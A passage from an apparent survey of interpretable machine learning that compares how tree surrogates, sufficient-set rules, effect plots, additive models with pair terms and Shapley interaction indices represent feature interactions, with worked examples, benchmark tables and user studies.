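A more accurate surrogate helps readers see interactions only if they can see the surrogate itself. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) also replace LIME's linear formula with a tree, in a system called *Tilia*. It sets the tree's depth, between two and ten, by cross-validation, testing each candidate on copies left out of the fitting. The table shows the R² on altered copies for random forests trained on five of their eight data sets. The iris figures are averages over its three classes.

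| Data | Features | LIME | Tilia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Speech sounds | 5 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Radar signals | 34 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Molecules | 168 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

R² rose by an average of 0.32 across the eight data sets. Some of this gain may come from curvature rather than interactions. An experiment with book reviews avoids that problem, because words are only present or absent. In the largest test, LIME had an R² of 0.92 for a logistic regression, which is additive in the log-odds, but only 0.59 for a decision tree. Tilia reached 0.999 for both. The gap between LIME's two scores suggests that interactions caused much of the error.

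Whether a tree improves the fit also depends on the sampling. Li and colleagues tried the tree with two LIME variants that choose their copies more carefully, one by following causal links between features and the other by clustering the data. The tree improved the fit in only 3 of 42 comparisons. They suggest that these copies vary too little for a more flexible surrogate to make a difference.

Tilia shows the reader one score per feature instead of its tree. To produce the scores, it calculates how much the splits on each feature reduce the error and sorts the results into a few levels of importance. Each score is positive for the predicted class and negative for all other classes, regardless of the direction of the feature's effect in the tree.

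Applying this procedure to the small functions shows how much it discards. Suppose the four inputs are equally common and the tree splits on x1 first. For AND, the split on x1 removes a third of the variance and the split on x2 removes the rest, so the scores are 1 and 2, although the features play the same role. OR gets the same scores. For XOR, the first split removes no variance, so x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 1. The tree represents each interaction exactly, but the printed list of scores doesn't show it.

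### The cost of additive functions

Trees can represent some interactions with few leaves but need many leaves to represent additive functions. An exact tree for a weighted sum of k binary features, all with nonzero weights, must test every feature on every path, because otherwise some leaf would contain two inputs with different outputs. The tree therefore needs 2^k leaves. For ten features that is 1,024 leaves, whereas a linear formula needs ten weights and a constant.

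With continuous features, no finite tree is exact. For a sum of s independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best possible R² with L leaves is 1 − L^(−2/s). With ten features, a tree with 1,024 leaves can divide each feature into only two ranges, which limits R² to 0.75. An R² of 0.99 would take ten billion leaves.

Fitting trees to noisy data has a further drawback, which Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021) analyse in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*. They consider outcomes that are the sum of s smooth one-feature curves plus noise, and trees in which each leaf predicts the average outcome of its cases. They prove that if the algorithm uses one set of data to choose the leaves and another to compute the averages, the expected squared error falls no faster than n^(−2/(s+2)), where n is the number of cases.

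Halving the error at this rate takes 64 times as much data with ten features and 2,048 times as much with twenty. Methods designed for additive models can achieve a rate of n^(−2/3) for a fixed number of features, at which halving the error takes less than three times as much data.

The bound holds even if someone who knows the true function chooses the leaves, because each leaf still averages only its own cases. A tree for SUM, for example, estimates the effect of x2 separately in its two branches, although the effect is the same in both. In simulations with 50 features, 10 or 20 of which mattered, standard trees improved about as slowly as the theorem predicts. Random forests improved faster, but still more slowly than the best additive methods can.

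A surrogate imitates a model whose outputs contain no noise, so the theorem applies less directly. The number of leaves is still a problem, since a tree may be large only because the model adds up many features.

### Missing XOR

Most algorithms build a tree greedily. They choose the question that most reduces the variance within the resulting groups, then repeat this in each group. With four equally common inputs, the first question removes only the variance that one feature accounts for alone, which is zero for XOR.

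If x1 and x2 are the only features, the algorithm can still find XOR by making the first split despite its zero gain, because the second split then removes all the variance. But an algorithm that requires a minimum gain stops before the first split. With many irrelevant features, random variation in the sample gives some of them a small apparent gain, so the tree may split on those first and reach its depth limit or run out of data before it has split on both x1 and x2. Tan and colleagues note that additive data don't cause this kind of problem for greedy algorithms.

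A narrow neighbourhood makes XOR easier for a local tree to find. Suppose we explain the input (1,1) and each perturbed copy keeps each feature with probability ¾. The output is then 1 in a quarter of the copies with x1 on and in three-quarters of those with x1 off, so a first split on x1 removes a fifth of the output's variance.

### Linear models in the leaves

A compromise is to put a linear or additive model in each leaf instead of a constant. SUM then needs no splits. AND, OR and XOR each need one split on x1, with a different slope for x2 in each leaf. The slopes at x1 = 0 and x1 = 1 are 0 and 1 for AND, 1 and 0 for OR, and 1 and −1 for XOR. Subtracting the first slope from the second gives the second difference. If the leaf models fit the separate effects of the features well, a split now indicates an interaction.

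With a linear formula in each leaf, a tree algorithm that fits new slopes for every possible split can also detect XOR, because the first split already gives a perfect fit. The difficulty returns with three features. If the output is 1 when an odd number of them are on, splitting on one feature leaves an XOR-like pattern in each leaf. No linear formula can fit that pattern, so the first split again shows no gain.

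Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) compared four algorithms for building model-based trees in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*. They fitted the trees to whole models rather than to neighbourhoods of single inputs, using 1,000 training cases and repeating each simulation 100 times.

| Algorithm | How it chooses the feature to split on | Recommended for |
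|---|---|---|
| SLIM | tries every split and refits the leaves | subgroups with different slopes |
| GUIDE | tests whether the signs of the errors depend on a feature or a pair | subgroups with different slopes |
| MOB | tests whether the fitted coefficients change along a feature | smooth interactions |
| CTree | tests for an association between features and the fit's error pattern | smooth interactions |

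In one simulated function, the slope of x2 was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on a binary feature and on whether x1 was above its average, so four leaves are enough to represent it. At the setting examined most closely, SLIM and GUIDE always produced four leaves when imitating a boosted-tree model. MOB and CTree tended to split on x2 itself, which required many more leaves and still gave a worse fit.

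All four algorithms needed many leaves to approximate smooth interactions closely. The test function was x1 + 4x2 + 3x2x3, with each feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. The product accounts for 15% of the variance, so a single linear formula has an R² of 0.85. Dividing x3 into m equal ranges, each with its own linear formula, reduces the unexplained share of the variance to 0.15/m². R² should therefore be 0.963 with two leaves and 0.9994 with sixteen, though the reader of the larger tree sees sixteen formulas instead of one product. SLIM's results on a linear model that included the product matched these values almost exactly.

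MOB and CTree produced more stable trees for this function, so Herbinger and colleagues recommend them for smooth interactions and also suggest considering additive models with pair terms. If the separate effects are curved, linear leaves cause extra splits that are unrelated to interactions. Fitting curves in the leaves, which SLIM supports, avoids these splits.

### Single rules and sufficient sets

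A path through a tree is one kind of rule. *Anchors*, a 2018 method from the researchers who introduced LIME, searches for a rule directly. As Guidotti and colleagues describe it, the algorithm adds conditions such as "credit history = critical" until at least 95% of the altered copies that meet them get the same decision as the original. This percentage is the rule's *precision*. Among rules that are precise enough, the algorithm picks one that applies to many cases.

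If a rule has 100% precision, its features form a *sufficient set*, meaning that fixing them guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. At (1,1), a sufficient set for AND must contain both features, while either feature alone is sufficient for OR. The sets therefore distinguish AND from OR, whereas Shapley values with a baseline of zeros are the same for both.

But they don't distinguish AND from SUM, because keeping SUM's output at exactly 1 also requires both features. They also don't distinguish XOR from "not both", because both functions output 0 at (1,1) and require both features to keep it there. Yet switching both features off changes only the output of "not both".

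A set also doesn't show how much each feature contributes. Suppose a model outputs "yes" when 100x1 + x2 exceeds 100.5. Both features are necessary for a "yes" at (1,1), but the set doesn't show that x1 contributes a hundred times as much to the sum as x2.

A single sufficient set also leaves out the alternatives. An explanation of OR that includes only x1 doesn't show that x2 would have been enough. If a model outputs "yes" when at least five of ten features are on, and all ten are on, there are 252 smallest sufficient sets. In a credit example from Guidotti and colleagues, LORE and Anchors give different rules for the same decision. The Anchors rule includes a critical credit history and a loan of at most 18 months. The LORE rule combines the same credit history with the loan amount, home ownership and the absence of other debtors.

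Repeated runs can also give different rules. In a test on the credit data with a support vector machine, another type of classifier, the features used in ten runs had an average overlap of 0.32 for Anchors and 0.82 for LORE. An overlap of 1 means the sets of features were identical.

The precision of a rule depends on how the method generates its copies. With independent features that are each on half the time, fixing x1 alone gives a precision of 50% for AND. If the copies preserve a correlation that makes the two features agree in 96% of cases, fixing x1 alone is enough to pass the 95% threshold, and the rule no longer includes x2.

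### Finding the smallest sufficient set

The set of all features is always sufficient, so researchers look for the smallest sufficient set. This is easy in an additive model. Suppose the model answers "yes" when 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 is at least 2.5, and all three features are on. The score is 6, which is 3.5 above the threshold. Letting x3 vary can lower the score by 1, x2 by 2 and x1 by 3. We start with the features that can lower it least. Letting both x3 and x2 vary lowers the score by at most 3, so the answer stays "yes" and x1 alone is sufficient.

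This procedure fails when features interact, because the effect of letting several features vary together is no longer the sum of their separate effects. For OR at (1,1), letting either feature vary alone leaves the output at 1, but letting both vary can change it to 0.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) examines the consequences for neural additive models, which are GAMs whose terms are small neural networks, and allows terms for groups of features. To check whether a set of features is sufficient, the paper uses a *verifier*, a program that searches for a permitted change to the other features that would alter the decision. Each check can be slow, but without interactions, the number of checks needed to find a smallest sufficient set grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

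Their main result is that this advantage disappears once terms may involve some constant number of features. Finding a smallest set is then as hard as it is for general neural networks, and the problem is in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. Under standard assumptions, finding such a set can take more than a polynomial number of verifier checks.

The published proof has a gap because it relies on logical formulas in which one term of limited length contains every variable. This limits the number of variables, so a computer can solve the formulas quickly by trying every case.

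A different construction proves the theorem. It starts from the problem, known to be this hard, of deciding whether we can set some switches so that at least one condition on a list holds however an opponent sets the remaining switches. Each condition involves three switches. We represent each of our own switches by two binary features, one for "on" and one for "off", and explain an input in which all features equal 1. The score starts at −½, gains 1 for every condition that holds, and loses a large amount if both features of a switch are 0. If the set may contain only as many features as we have switches, it must include exactly one feature from each pair, which amounts to choosing a setting. The set is sufficient exactly when that setting makes at least one condition hold whatever the opponent chooses.

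Each term in this score involves at most three features. A standard substitution replaces each three-feature product with pair terms and an extra feature, so even a model with only pair terms can be this hard to explain.

Refaeli and colleagues also identify two cases in which the number of rounds of checking again grows only in proportion to the model's size. One uses a stricter definition of sufficiency, in which each term is evaluated at its own worst values for the free features, even if two terms use different values for the same feature. The terms' worst-case values can then be added up, and an optimization program can search for the smallest set. The result is always sufficient in the ordinary sense too, but it may be larger than necessary. In their example, changing x2 changes one term from −2 to 3 and another from 3 to −2. The total is 1 either way, so x2 can safely vary. Under the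 stricter definition, both terms count as −2, for a total of −4, so x2 must stay fixed.

The other case keeps the ordinary definition but requires the interactions to form small, separate groups. Two features belong to the same group if they share a term or a chain of shared terms connects them. Even a few interactions can therefore form a large group. For example, nine pairs that link ten features in a chain put all ten into one group.

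The researchers tested both approaches on nine data sets, using models with pair terms, and compared them with two greedy methods. Both greedy methods start with all features and remove one at a time as long as the verifier confirms that the rest are sufficient. The second method uses the features' influence on the output to choose the order. The table gives the average set size for models with small groups, as a percentage of all features.

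| Data | Smallest sets | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, ordered by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 31.3% | 66.3% | 54.8% |
| Home-equity credit | 21.1% | 55.2% | 62.3% |
| Reoffending | 19.7% | 31.5% | 23.7% |
| Californian houses | 15.7% | 16.9% | 15.8% |

On the German credit data set, finding the smallest set took under four minutes on average, compared with 51 minutes for the greedy method with a fixed order. The stricter definition was usually fast too, but it gave the smallest average sets on only four of the nine data sets.

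These guarantees cover only inputs within a distance of 0.1 from the original. For breast-cancer data with 30 features, the smallest sets contained 1.6% of the features on average, or about half a feature. The empty set was therefore sufficient in many cases, meaning no permitted change to the features would have altered the diagnosis. This is useful evidence that the prediction is stable, but it does not show which features led to the prediction or how they combine.

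## Effect plots and additive models with pair terms

A plot can show a feature's effect at every value, whereas a tree shows it only for a few ranges. The most common kind is the *partial dependence plot*, a curve with the feature's values along the horizontal axis. The height of the curve at each value is the model's average prediction when every case in the data is given that value and its other features are left unchanged. An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) plot shows the same predictions without averaging them, so it has one curve per case.

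### Average curves and individual curves

The table shows both plots for x1 in the four small functions, when all four inputs are equally common. Each entry gives the height of the curve at x1 = 0 and at x1 = 1.

| Function | Partial dependence | Individual curve, x2 = 0 | Individual curve, x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUM | ¼ → ¾ | 0 → ½ | ½ → 1 |
| AND | 0 → ½ | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| OR | ½ → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
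| XOR | ½ → ½ | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 |

The partial dependence curve of XOR is flat at ½, although switching x1 always changes the output. The curves for SUM, AND and OR all rise by ½. If we subtract ¼ from SUM, its curves become identical to those of AND, even though only AND has an interaction. Partial dependence plots for single features therefore cannot show an interaction.

The individual curves can show the interaction. For XOR, one curve has a slope of +1 and the other a slope of −1, so they cross. If x1 doesn't interact with any other feature, all its individual curves are parallel, as they are for SUM. So if any two curves are not parallel, x1 must interact with at least one other feature.

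The curves for x1 don't show which feature x1 interacts with. If a model has ten features, crossing curves for x1 could come from an interaction with any of the other nine. The curves also don't show the sign of the interaction. The function x1(1 − x2) produces the same two curves for x1 as AND does, one flat at 0 and one rising to 1, but its second difference is −1 instead of +1. To get the sign, the reader has to know which curve belongs to which value of x2.

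Colouring the curves by the value of a second feature solves this if the reader picks the right feature. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) describes a method called REPID that automates the choice. REPID fits a decision tree that uses the other features to divide the curves into groups with similar shapes, much like the trees with additive models in their leaves. The features the tree splits on are the ones that interact with the plotted feature.

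### Correlated features

Like other methods that use random values, partial dependence can create impossible inputs. Kleinau and colleagues point out that in data on bicycle rentals, changing the month without changing the season produces July days in winter.

*Accumulated local effects* (ALE) plots avoid most of these combinations because they never move a case further than the width of a short interval. The method divides the feature's range into such intervals. For each case in an interval, it sets the feature to the interval's lower end and then its upper end, keeps the other features fixed, and records the change in the prediction. It averages these changes within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right.

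A simpler option is to change nothing and plot the average prediction of the real cases at each value. The three methods can give very different curves. Suppose x1 and x2 both average zero and are almost identical in every case. Up to a constant, the curves for x1 are:

| Function | Partial dependence | ALE | Average of real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | x1 | x1 | 2x1 |
| x1x2 | 0 | ½x1² | x1² |

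For the additive function, the average of real cases has twice the correct slope because it includes the effect of x2. Partial dependence and ALE both give the correct slope. For the product, partial dependence is flat, while ALE gives a curve that a reader would mistake for a curved effect of x1 alone. The additive function ½x1² + ½x2² has the same ALE curves. ALE avoids unrealistic inputs, but a plot for one feature still can't show an interaction. With binary features, ALE has only one interval, and its curve for XOR is flat, just like the partial dependence curve.

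### Plots over two features

The same procedure works for two features at once. Setting both to every combination of values gives a surface, usually drawn as a heatmap. For the four small functions, the heatmap is the table of four outputs, so it shows the interaction completely.

A two-feature heatmap averages over any third feature, so it doesn't show how that feature interacts with the other two. If a function is 1 when an odd number of three binary features are on, all three of its two-feature heatmaps are ½ everywhere. For the product x1x2x3, the heatmap for x1 and x2 looks like AND at half the height and doesn't show that x3 also has to be on.

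It also takes some work to see the interaction in a heatmap, because the colours include each feature's separate effect. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) isolates the interaction by subtracting the row and column averages from each cell and adding back the overall average. In one example, the rows are (100, 120), (90, 110) and (70, 90). Moving from the left column to the right adds 20 in every row, so the table is additive and the remainders are all zero. Changing the last cell from 90 to 130 creates an interaction, and the remainders become (6.7, −6.7), (6.7, −6.7) and (−13.3, 13.3). Changing that one cell affects all six remainders because it also shifts the averages.

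### Friedman's H-statistic

A model with 20 features has 190 pairs, which is too many heatmaps to look through. The *H-statistic*, from the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu, reduces each heatmap to a number. H² is the average squared remainder divided by the variance of the whole surface. It is 0 for an additive surface and 1 for pure interaction.

For AND with equally common inputs, the averages are 0 and ½ for both the rows and the columns, and the overall average is ¼. The remainder at (1,1) is 1 − ½ − ½ + ¼ = ¼, and the other three remainders are also ¼ in size. The average squared remainder is 1/16 and the variance of the surface is 3/16, so H² is ⅓ and H is about 0.58. OR has the same H because its remainders differ from AND's only in sign, which squaring removes. H is 0 for SUM and 1 for XOR.

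*A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) uses the statistic on a neural network with four input features. H was between 0.04 and 0.18 for the six pairs, and the paper concludes that the network is mostly additive. These values show that interactions account for little of each two-feature surface, but they don't rule out interactions among three or four features, which such surfaces may average away.

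Dividing by the total variance causes trouble when people use H to rank pairs. Adding 10x1 to AND doesn't change the interaction but lowers H² from 0.33 to 0.002, while an XOR pattern that moves the output by only 0.01 still has an H² of 1. Gao and Sun work out exactly when the division reverses a ranking, and recommend ranking without it. In their tests on simulated data, ranking by the undivided remainder put 88% of the true interactions among the top 15 pairs, compared with 48% for H² on the same fitted models.

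Even a large remainder may be noise that the model has fitted. Gao and Sun therefore train two models on separate parts of the data and check whether the second reproduces the pattern found in the first. On French car-insurance data, the strongest pair was vehicle age and brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of its pattern. The fifth strongest pair was vehicle age and region, but the second model reproduced only 3% of its pattern, so a heatmap of that pair would have shown mostly noise.

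### Building the pairs into the model

The plots so far summarize a model that may contain more than they show. A generalized additive model (GAM) has nothing else to show, because its curves are the model. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, write the version with interactions as:

g(expected outcome) = β + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fI(xI)

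Here β is a constant, each fj is a curve for one feature and each fI is a term for a group of features. The function g sets the scale, which is usually the log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. If every group is a pair, the model is called a GA²M. A reader can look up a case's value on every curve and heatmap, add these values to β and get the exact prediction on that scale.

The best-known GA²M is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM). It works through the features in turn and builds its curves from many small decision trees, each using one feature. It then adds heatmaps for a limited number of feature pairs.

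The standard method for choosing the pairs, FAST, starts with the errors left by the one-feature curves. For each pair, it splits each feature once to make four quadrants and predicts the average error in each. It ranks pairs by how much squared error their best quadrants remove. Although a greedy tree can miss XOR, FAST finds it easily because the one-feature curves leave all of it in the errors and the quadrants fit it perfectly. But if the outcome depends on whether an odd number of three features are on, the average error is zero in every quadrant of every pair, so FAST cannot detect the interaction.

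Jia and colleagues guide the search with a larger model, TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial tables. Their system, TabDistill, first fits TabPFN, then looks for groups of up to three features that interact in its individual predictions and gives the most frequent groups to an EBM. They compared nine methods of selecting one to eight interactions on small data sets. For regression, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.5 and FAST 4.6, where 1 is best. The advantage shrank as the number of interactions grew, presumably because any method can include the important ones when it is allowed more.

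An additive model can get most of the benefit of pair terms from only a few pairs. On the insurance data, the pairs that passed Gao and Sun's replication test gave 90% of the improvement from including every pair.

### One function, two sets of plots

A GA²M determines its predictions, but it does not determine its plots. Any curve in x1 can move from the x1 plot into a heatmap that includes x1 without changing a single prediction. AND, for example, can be written in two ways:

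- x1x2
- −¼ + ½x1 + ½x2 + (x1 − ½)(x2 − ½)

Multiplying out the second line gives the first. The plots look nothing alike:

| | Curve for x1 | Curve for x2 | Heatmap at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | flat | flat | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Second version | rises by ½ | rises by ½ | ¼, −¼, −¼, ¼ |

A reader would conclude from the first set of plots that neither feature has any effect by itself, and from the second that both do. The heatmaps share only their second difference, which is 1.

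Functional ANOVA determines which version to use by requiring every row and column of a heatmap to average zero over the data. Any nonzero row or column average belongs in the curves. When the inputs are equally common, this rule selects the second version. Lengerich and colleagues' purification algorithm applies the rule to fitted models by repeatedly moving these averages out of the heatmaps.

The result depends on the data as well as the model. If x1 is on in 90% of cases, independently of x2, the curve for x2 rises by 0.9 instead of ½ under the same rule, because x2 now makes a difference in 90% of cases. Two hospitals could therefore get different curves from the same model if each plots it on its own patients.

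No such rule can make the plots of different models agree. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that several GAMs can predict about equally well and still have very different plots, because they are different functions. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, adds that the heatmaps of EBMs are often too irregular to check against what experts know. Koike's alternative limits every heatmap to a single smooth hill, which may be lopsided. On six data sets, it was about as accurate as ordinary GAMs and came close to GA²Ms.

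### How much accuracy the restriction costs

If a GA²M predicts as well as an unrestricted model, there is little reason to look for interactions among three or more features. Enouen and Liu use a similar comparison to decide when to trust Shapley values. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) provides a much broader comparison, using 51 data sets selected by hand from 1,053. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standings from autumn 2026, when the benchmark covered 99 entries.

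TabArena rates methods with the Elo system used in chess. A default random forest has 1,000 points, and a method that leads another by 400 points has ten-to-one odds of being more accurate on a data set. The *shortfall* in the table is how much lower the best method's error is, on average, than that of the method listed.

| Method | Elo, 2025 | Shortfall, 2025 | Elo, 2026 | Shortfall, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
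| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% | 988 | 33.8% |
| EBM | 1,292 | 14.4% | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 8.3% | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained network) | – | – | 1,957 | 4.4% |

The first three methods had their settings tuned and several versions combined. Based on the ratings, LightGBM would beat an EBM about 80% of the time in 2025 and about 71% in 2026, though the two years are not strictly comparable because the pool of opponents changed. With default settings, the two methods were about level in both years: the EBM had 1,202 points to LightGBM's 1,206 in 2025, and 1,192 to 1,184 in 2026. Much of LightGBM's lead therefore appears only after tuning and combining, so it is hard to attribute to higher-order interactions alone. The pretrained network is far ahead of both, but it has also learned from a huge number of other tables.

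EBMs did better in other comparisons. On a collection of regression data sets, Jia and colleagues found that an EBM with four selected interactions had a better average rank than XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, but a worse one than TabPFN. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested only interpretable methods, on 216 data sets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, performed best in regression, while no method was consistently ahead in classification.

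None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of interaction order, since the methods differ in many other ways. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Cheon, Joo and Lee, 2026) comes closer to doing so. Its model, MJBoost, adds up the outputs of many units. Each unit applies a curve to each of several features, sums the results and applies another curve to the sum. The last curve creates the interactions, so limiting each unit to two features limits the model to pairwise interactions. The table shows how much the error on new data rose under two restrictions.

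| Data | No interactions | Pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Noise from aircraft wings | +248% | +65% |
| Energy use of buildings | +215% | +32% |
| Californian house prices | +23% | +5% |
| Power-plant output | +12% | +3% |
| Strength of concrete | +30% | +3% |
| Age of abalone | +3% | +2% |

Pair terms recover most of what the additive model loses, and on four of these six data sets the remaining loss is 5% or less. The other two come from engineering problems in which physical quantities act jointly. Across all 35 regression tasks in a standard benchmark, MJBoost was significantly more accurate than an EBM on 21 and less accurate on 2. On 32 binary classification tasks, the two models did equally well, and the EBM's average area under the ROC curve was 0.895, compared with 0.894 for tuned LightGBM.

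Cheon and colleagues also split their fitted models for the 35 tasks into pure terms, using random values for absent features. In the median model, the one-feature and pair terms together accounted for 99.2% of the variance of the predictions. Ferrere and colleagues tested their generalized decomposition on four families of models, and terms up to pairs gave an R² above 0.8 on every data set. This bound is looser, so higher-order effects could be larger in those models.

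The 0.8% left over from a share of 99.2% can matter. If a model explains 99.9% of an outcome's variance, dropping terms worth 0.8% raises the unexplained share from 0.1% to 0.9%, which triples the typical error. In Cheon and colleagues' models, removing the higher-order terms raised the error by a median of 4.1%. But the error rose by 252% for a ship's propulsion plant, by 401% for the outcome of auctions, and more than tenfold for video transcoding times and the frame rates of computer games.

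These figures overstate how much accuracy a model with pair terms would lose. For the aircraft-wing data, removing the higher-order terms raised the error from 1.10 to 3.41 decibels, but an EBM, which also has no such terms, had an error of only 1.55. The pure terms are the best summary when features are independent, which they are not in real data. An EBM can adjust its curves and heatmaps to the cases that occur.

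For house prices near Seattle, one-feature and pair terms reproduced 99.4% of the variance of MJBoost's predictions. Enlarging a house from 1,500 to 4,000 square feet raised the predicted price by $300,000 in the north of the county and $268,000 in the south. On a plot with one line for each latitude, this interaction appears as a small difference in slope. The model's error was $100,200 with all its terms, $104,100 without the higher-order terms, and $125,100 with the one-feature curves alone.

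### What readers make of the displays

A heatmap that shows the whole interaction is of little use to someone who cannot read it. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) interviewed 32 people with no technical knowledge of AI, recruited in and around Vancouver, using paper cards that mocked up 12 forms of explanation for tasks such as pricing a house or estimating the risk of diabetes. A researcher explained the cards to each participant and answered questions. The participants then picked and ranked the cards they found most useful for a given purpose.

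All of them understood bar charts of feature importance immediately, but only a few could correctly interpret a heatmap of two features, even after the introduction. This suggests that readers may struggle with such heatmaps. However, the paper gives no exact number, and the interviews were meant to guide design, not to measure comprehension, so they can't be used to estimate how many readers would struggle.

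The preference for bar charts had a drawback, because some participants treated the features as independent. One planned to concentrate on blood sugar and ignore calories because calories had the shorter bar, although the two are linked. Others noticed without prompting that interactions were missing. One participant, looking at a curve of price against floor area, objected that a smaller house built recently could sell for more than a larger one from 1980. People may thus want to know about interactions but be unable to read them from a heatmap. Participants suggested letting users choose a pair of features, or having the system point out the pairs that matter.

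FINCH, a tool by Kleinau and colleagues, replaces the heatmap with a series of line plots for one case. It starts with the average prediction at each value of a feature, such as predicted bicycle rentals by hour, which peak at rush hour. The user then adds a second feature. If the case is from a weekend, FINCH draws a new curve from weekend cases only, which has one broad afternoon peak instead of the rush-hour peaks. Restricting these cases to winter lowers the curve, more in the morning than in the evening. The previous curve stays visible, and shading marks the change.

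For XOR at (1,1), the first curve is flat, and adding x2 turns it into a line that falls from 1 to 0. This shows that x1 interacts with x2, whereas individual curves do not show which feature is involved. FINCH has no fixed limit on the number of features, but each step needs enough similar cases. It uses at least the 50 most similar ones, even if they are not very similar, and shows how they are distributed. It also ranks candidates for the next step by how strongly they interact with the features already chosen. When three features matter only in combination, no second feature appears to interact with the first, so the ranking does not help until the user happens to add one of the other two.

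FINCH uses only real cases, which avoids unrealistic combinations such as July days in winter but brings back the problem with correlated features. An optional view shifts the old curve up or down by a constant to separate an interaction from the new feature's own effect. For SUM at (1,1), when the two features agree in 90% of cases, this view shows the same false interaction of −0.4 as the removal rule that uses fitting values.

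Kleinau and colleagues tested FINCH with five machine-learning experts, one of whom had helped set its requirements. After a guided tutorial on the bicycle data, the participants worked alone on a model of diabetes risk, thinking aloud, and then filled in questionnaires. They gave FINCH 82 out of 100 on a standard usability scale and agreed that it helped them understand the model. All grasped the first step quickly, but some needed help with the later ones. All five struggled with the hardest view, which separates interactions from single effects, though three eventually felt they understood it. With so few participants and no comparison group, the study cannot show whether people read interactions more accurately from a series of curves than from a heatmap.

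## Scores for pairs and larger groups of features

A heatmap shows how two features combine at all their values. To explain one prediction, a single number per pair may be enough, and it can go in the same list as the scores for single features. For AND at (1,1) with the baseline (0,0), the list would be 0 for x1, 0 for x2 and 1 for the pair.

This list contains every pure term when there are two features, but with more features there are also terms for groups of three or more. An explanation of *order two* has entries only for single features and pairs, so it must either drop the terms for larger groups or spread them over those entries. Researchers have proposed several ways to spread them, and the choice can change the sign of a pair's score.

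### Four ways to score a pair

Two features may interact differently depending on which other features are present. For each set T of other features, the pair (i, j) has a second difference:

Δ(T) = F(T with i and j) − F(T with i) − F(T with j) + F(T)

The *Shapley interaction index* is a weighted average of these differences over all sets T:

I(i,j) = Σ Δ(T) × |T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)!

The weights come from random orders, as they do for Shapley values. The index treats i and j as one feature, puts all the features in a random order, and computes Δ for the features that come before the pair. It also equals i's Shapley value when j is always present minus its Shapley value when j is always absent. Guillermo Owen proposed the index for pairs in 1972, and Grabisch and Roubens extended it to larger groups in 1999, according to *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan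 and Agarwal, 2019).

Expressed in pure terms, a pair's index is the pair's own term, plus half of every three-way term that includes the pair, a third of every four-way term that does, and so on. Ordinary Shapley values already add up to the whole output, so listing these scores alongside them counts the interactions twice.

Three later methods produce lists that add up correctly:

- *n-Shapley values*, from Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, keep the Shapley interaction index for groups of the highest order, n, and correct the smaller groups. At order two, each feature's score is its Shapley value minus half of all its pair scores.
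- The *Shapley-Taylor index*, from Dhamdhere and colleagues, gives every group below the highest order its pure term and nothing else. It divides each larger term equally among the groups of the highest order within it.
- *Faith-Shap*, from Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), chooses the scores that best predict the model's output for every subset of features. It minimizes a weighted squared error, with the most weight on very small and very large subsets, and requires exact predictions for the empty and full sets.

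### Where the larger terms go

The function x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 shows the difference. At (1,1,1) with a baseline of zeros, each of its five terms equals 1. The table gives the function's scores at order two.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x1 and x2 | x1 and x3 | x2 and x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure terms, three-way term dropped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Shapley values and interaction index | 11/6 | 11/6 | 4/3 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 7½ |
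| n-Shapley values | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 |
| Faith-Shap | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5 |

Shapley-Taylor gives each pair a third of the three-way term. The n-Shapley values give each pair half, which is half a unit too much in total, so they subtract a sixth from each feature. In every list here except the first, x1 and x3 have a positive pair score. They interact only when x2 is present, but no entry in those lists shows this condition.

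Dhamdhere and colleagues object to scores that take something away from single features. If a function is x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1x2x3, each feature adds 1 by itself, but its n-Shapley value is 1 − c/6, which is negative when c exceeds 6. (They print 1 − c/3, but their own formula gives 1 − c/6.)

Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values agree on three-way terms but not on terms with more features. The next table shows how much of a single term of size 1 goes to each pair and each feature at order two.

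| Features in the term | Shapley-Taylor: pair, feature | Faith-Shap: pair, feature | n-Shapley: pair, feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33, 0 | 0.50, −0.17 | 0.50, −0.17 |
| 4 | 0.17, 0 | 0.30, −0.20 | 0.33, −0.25 |
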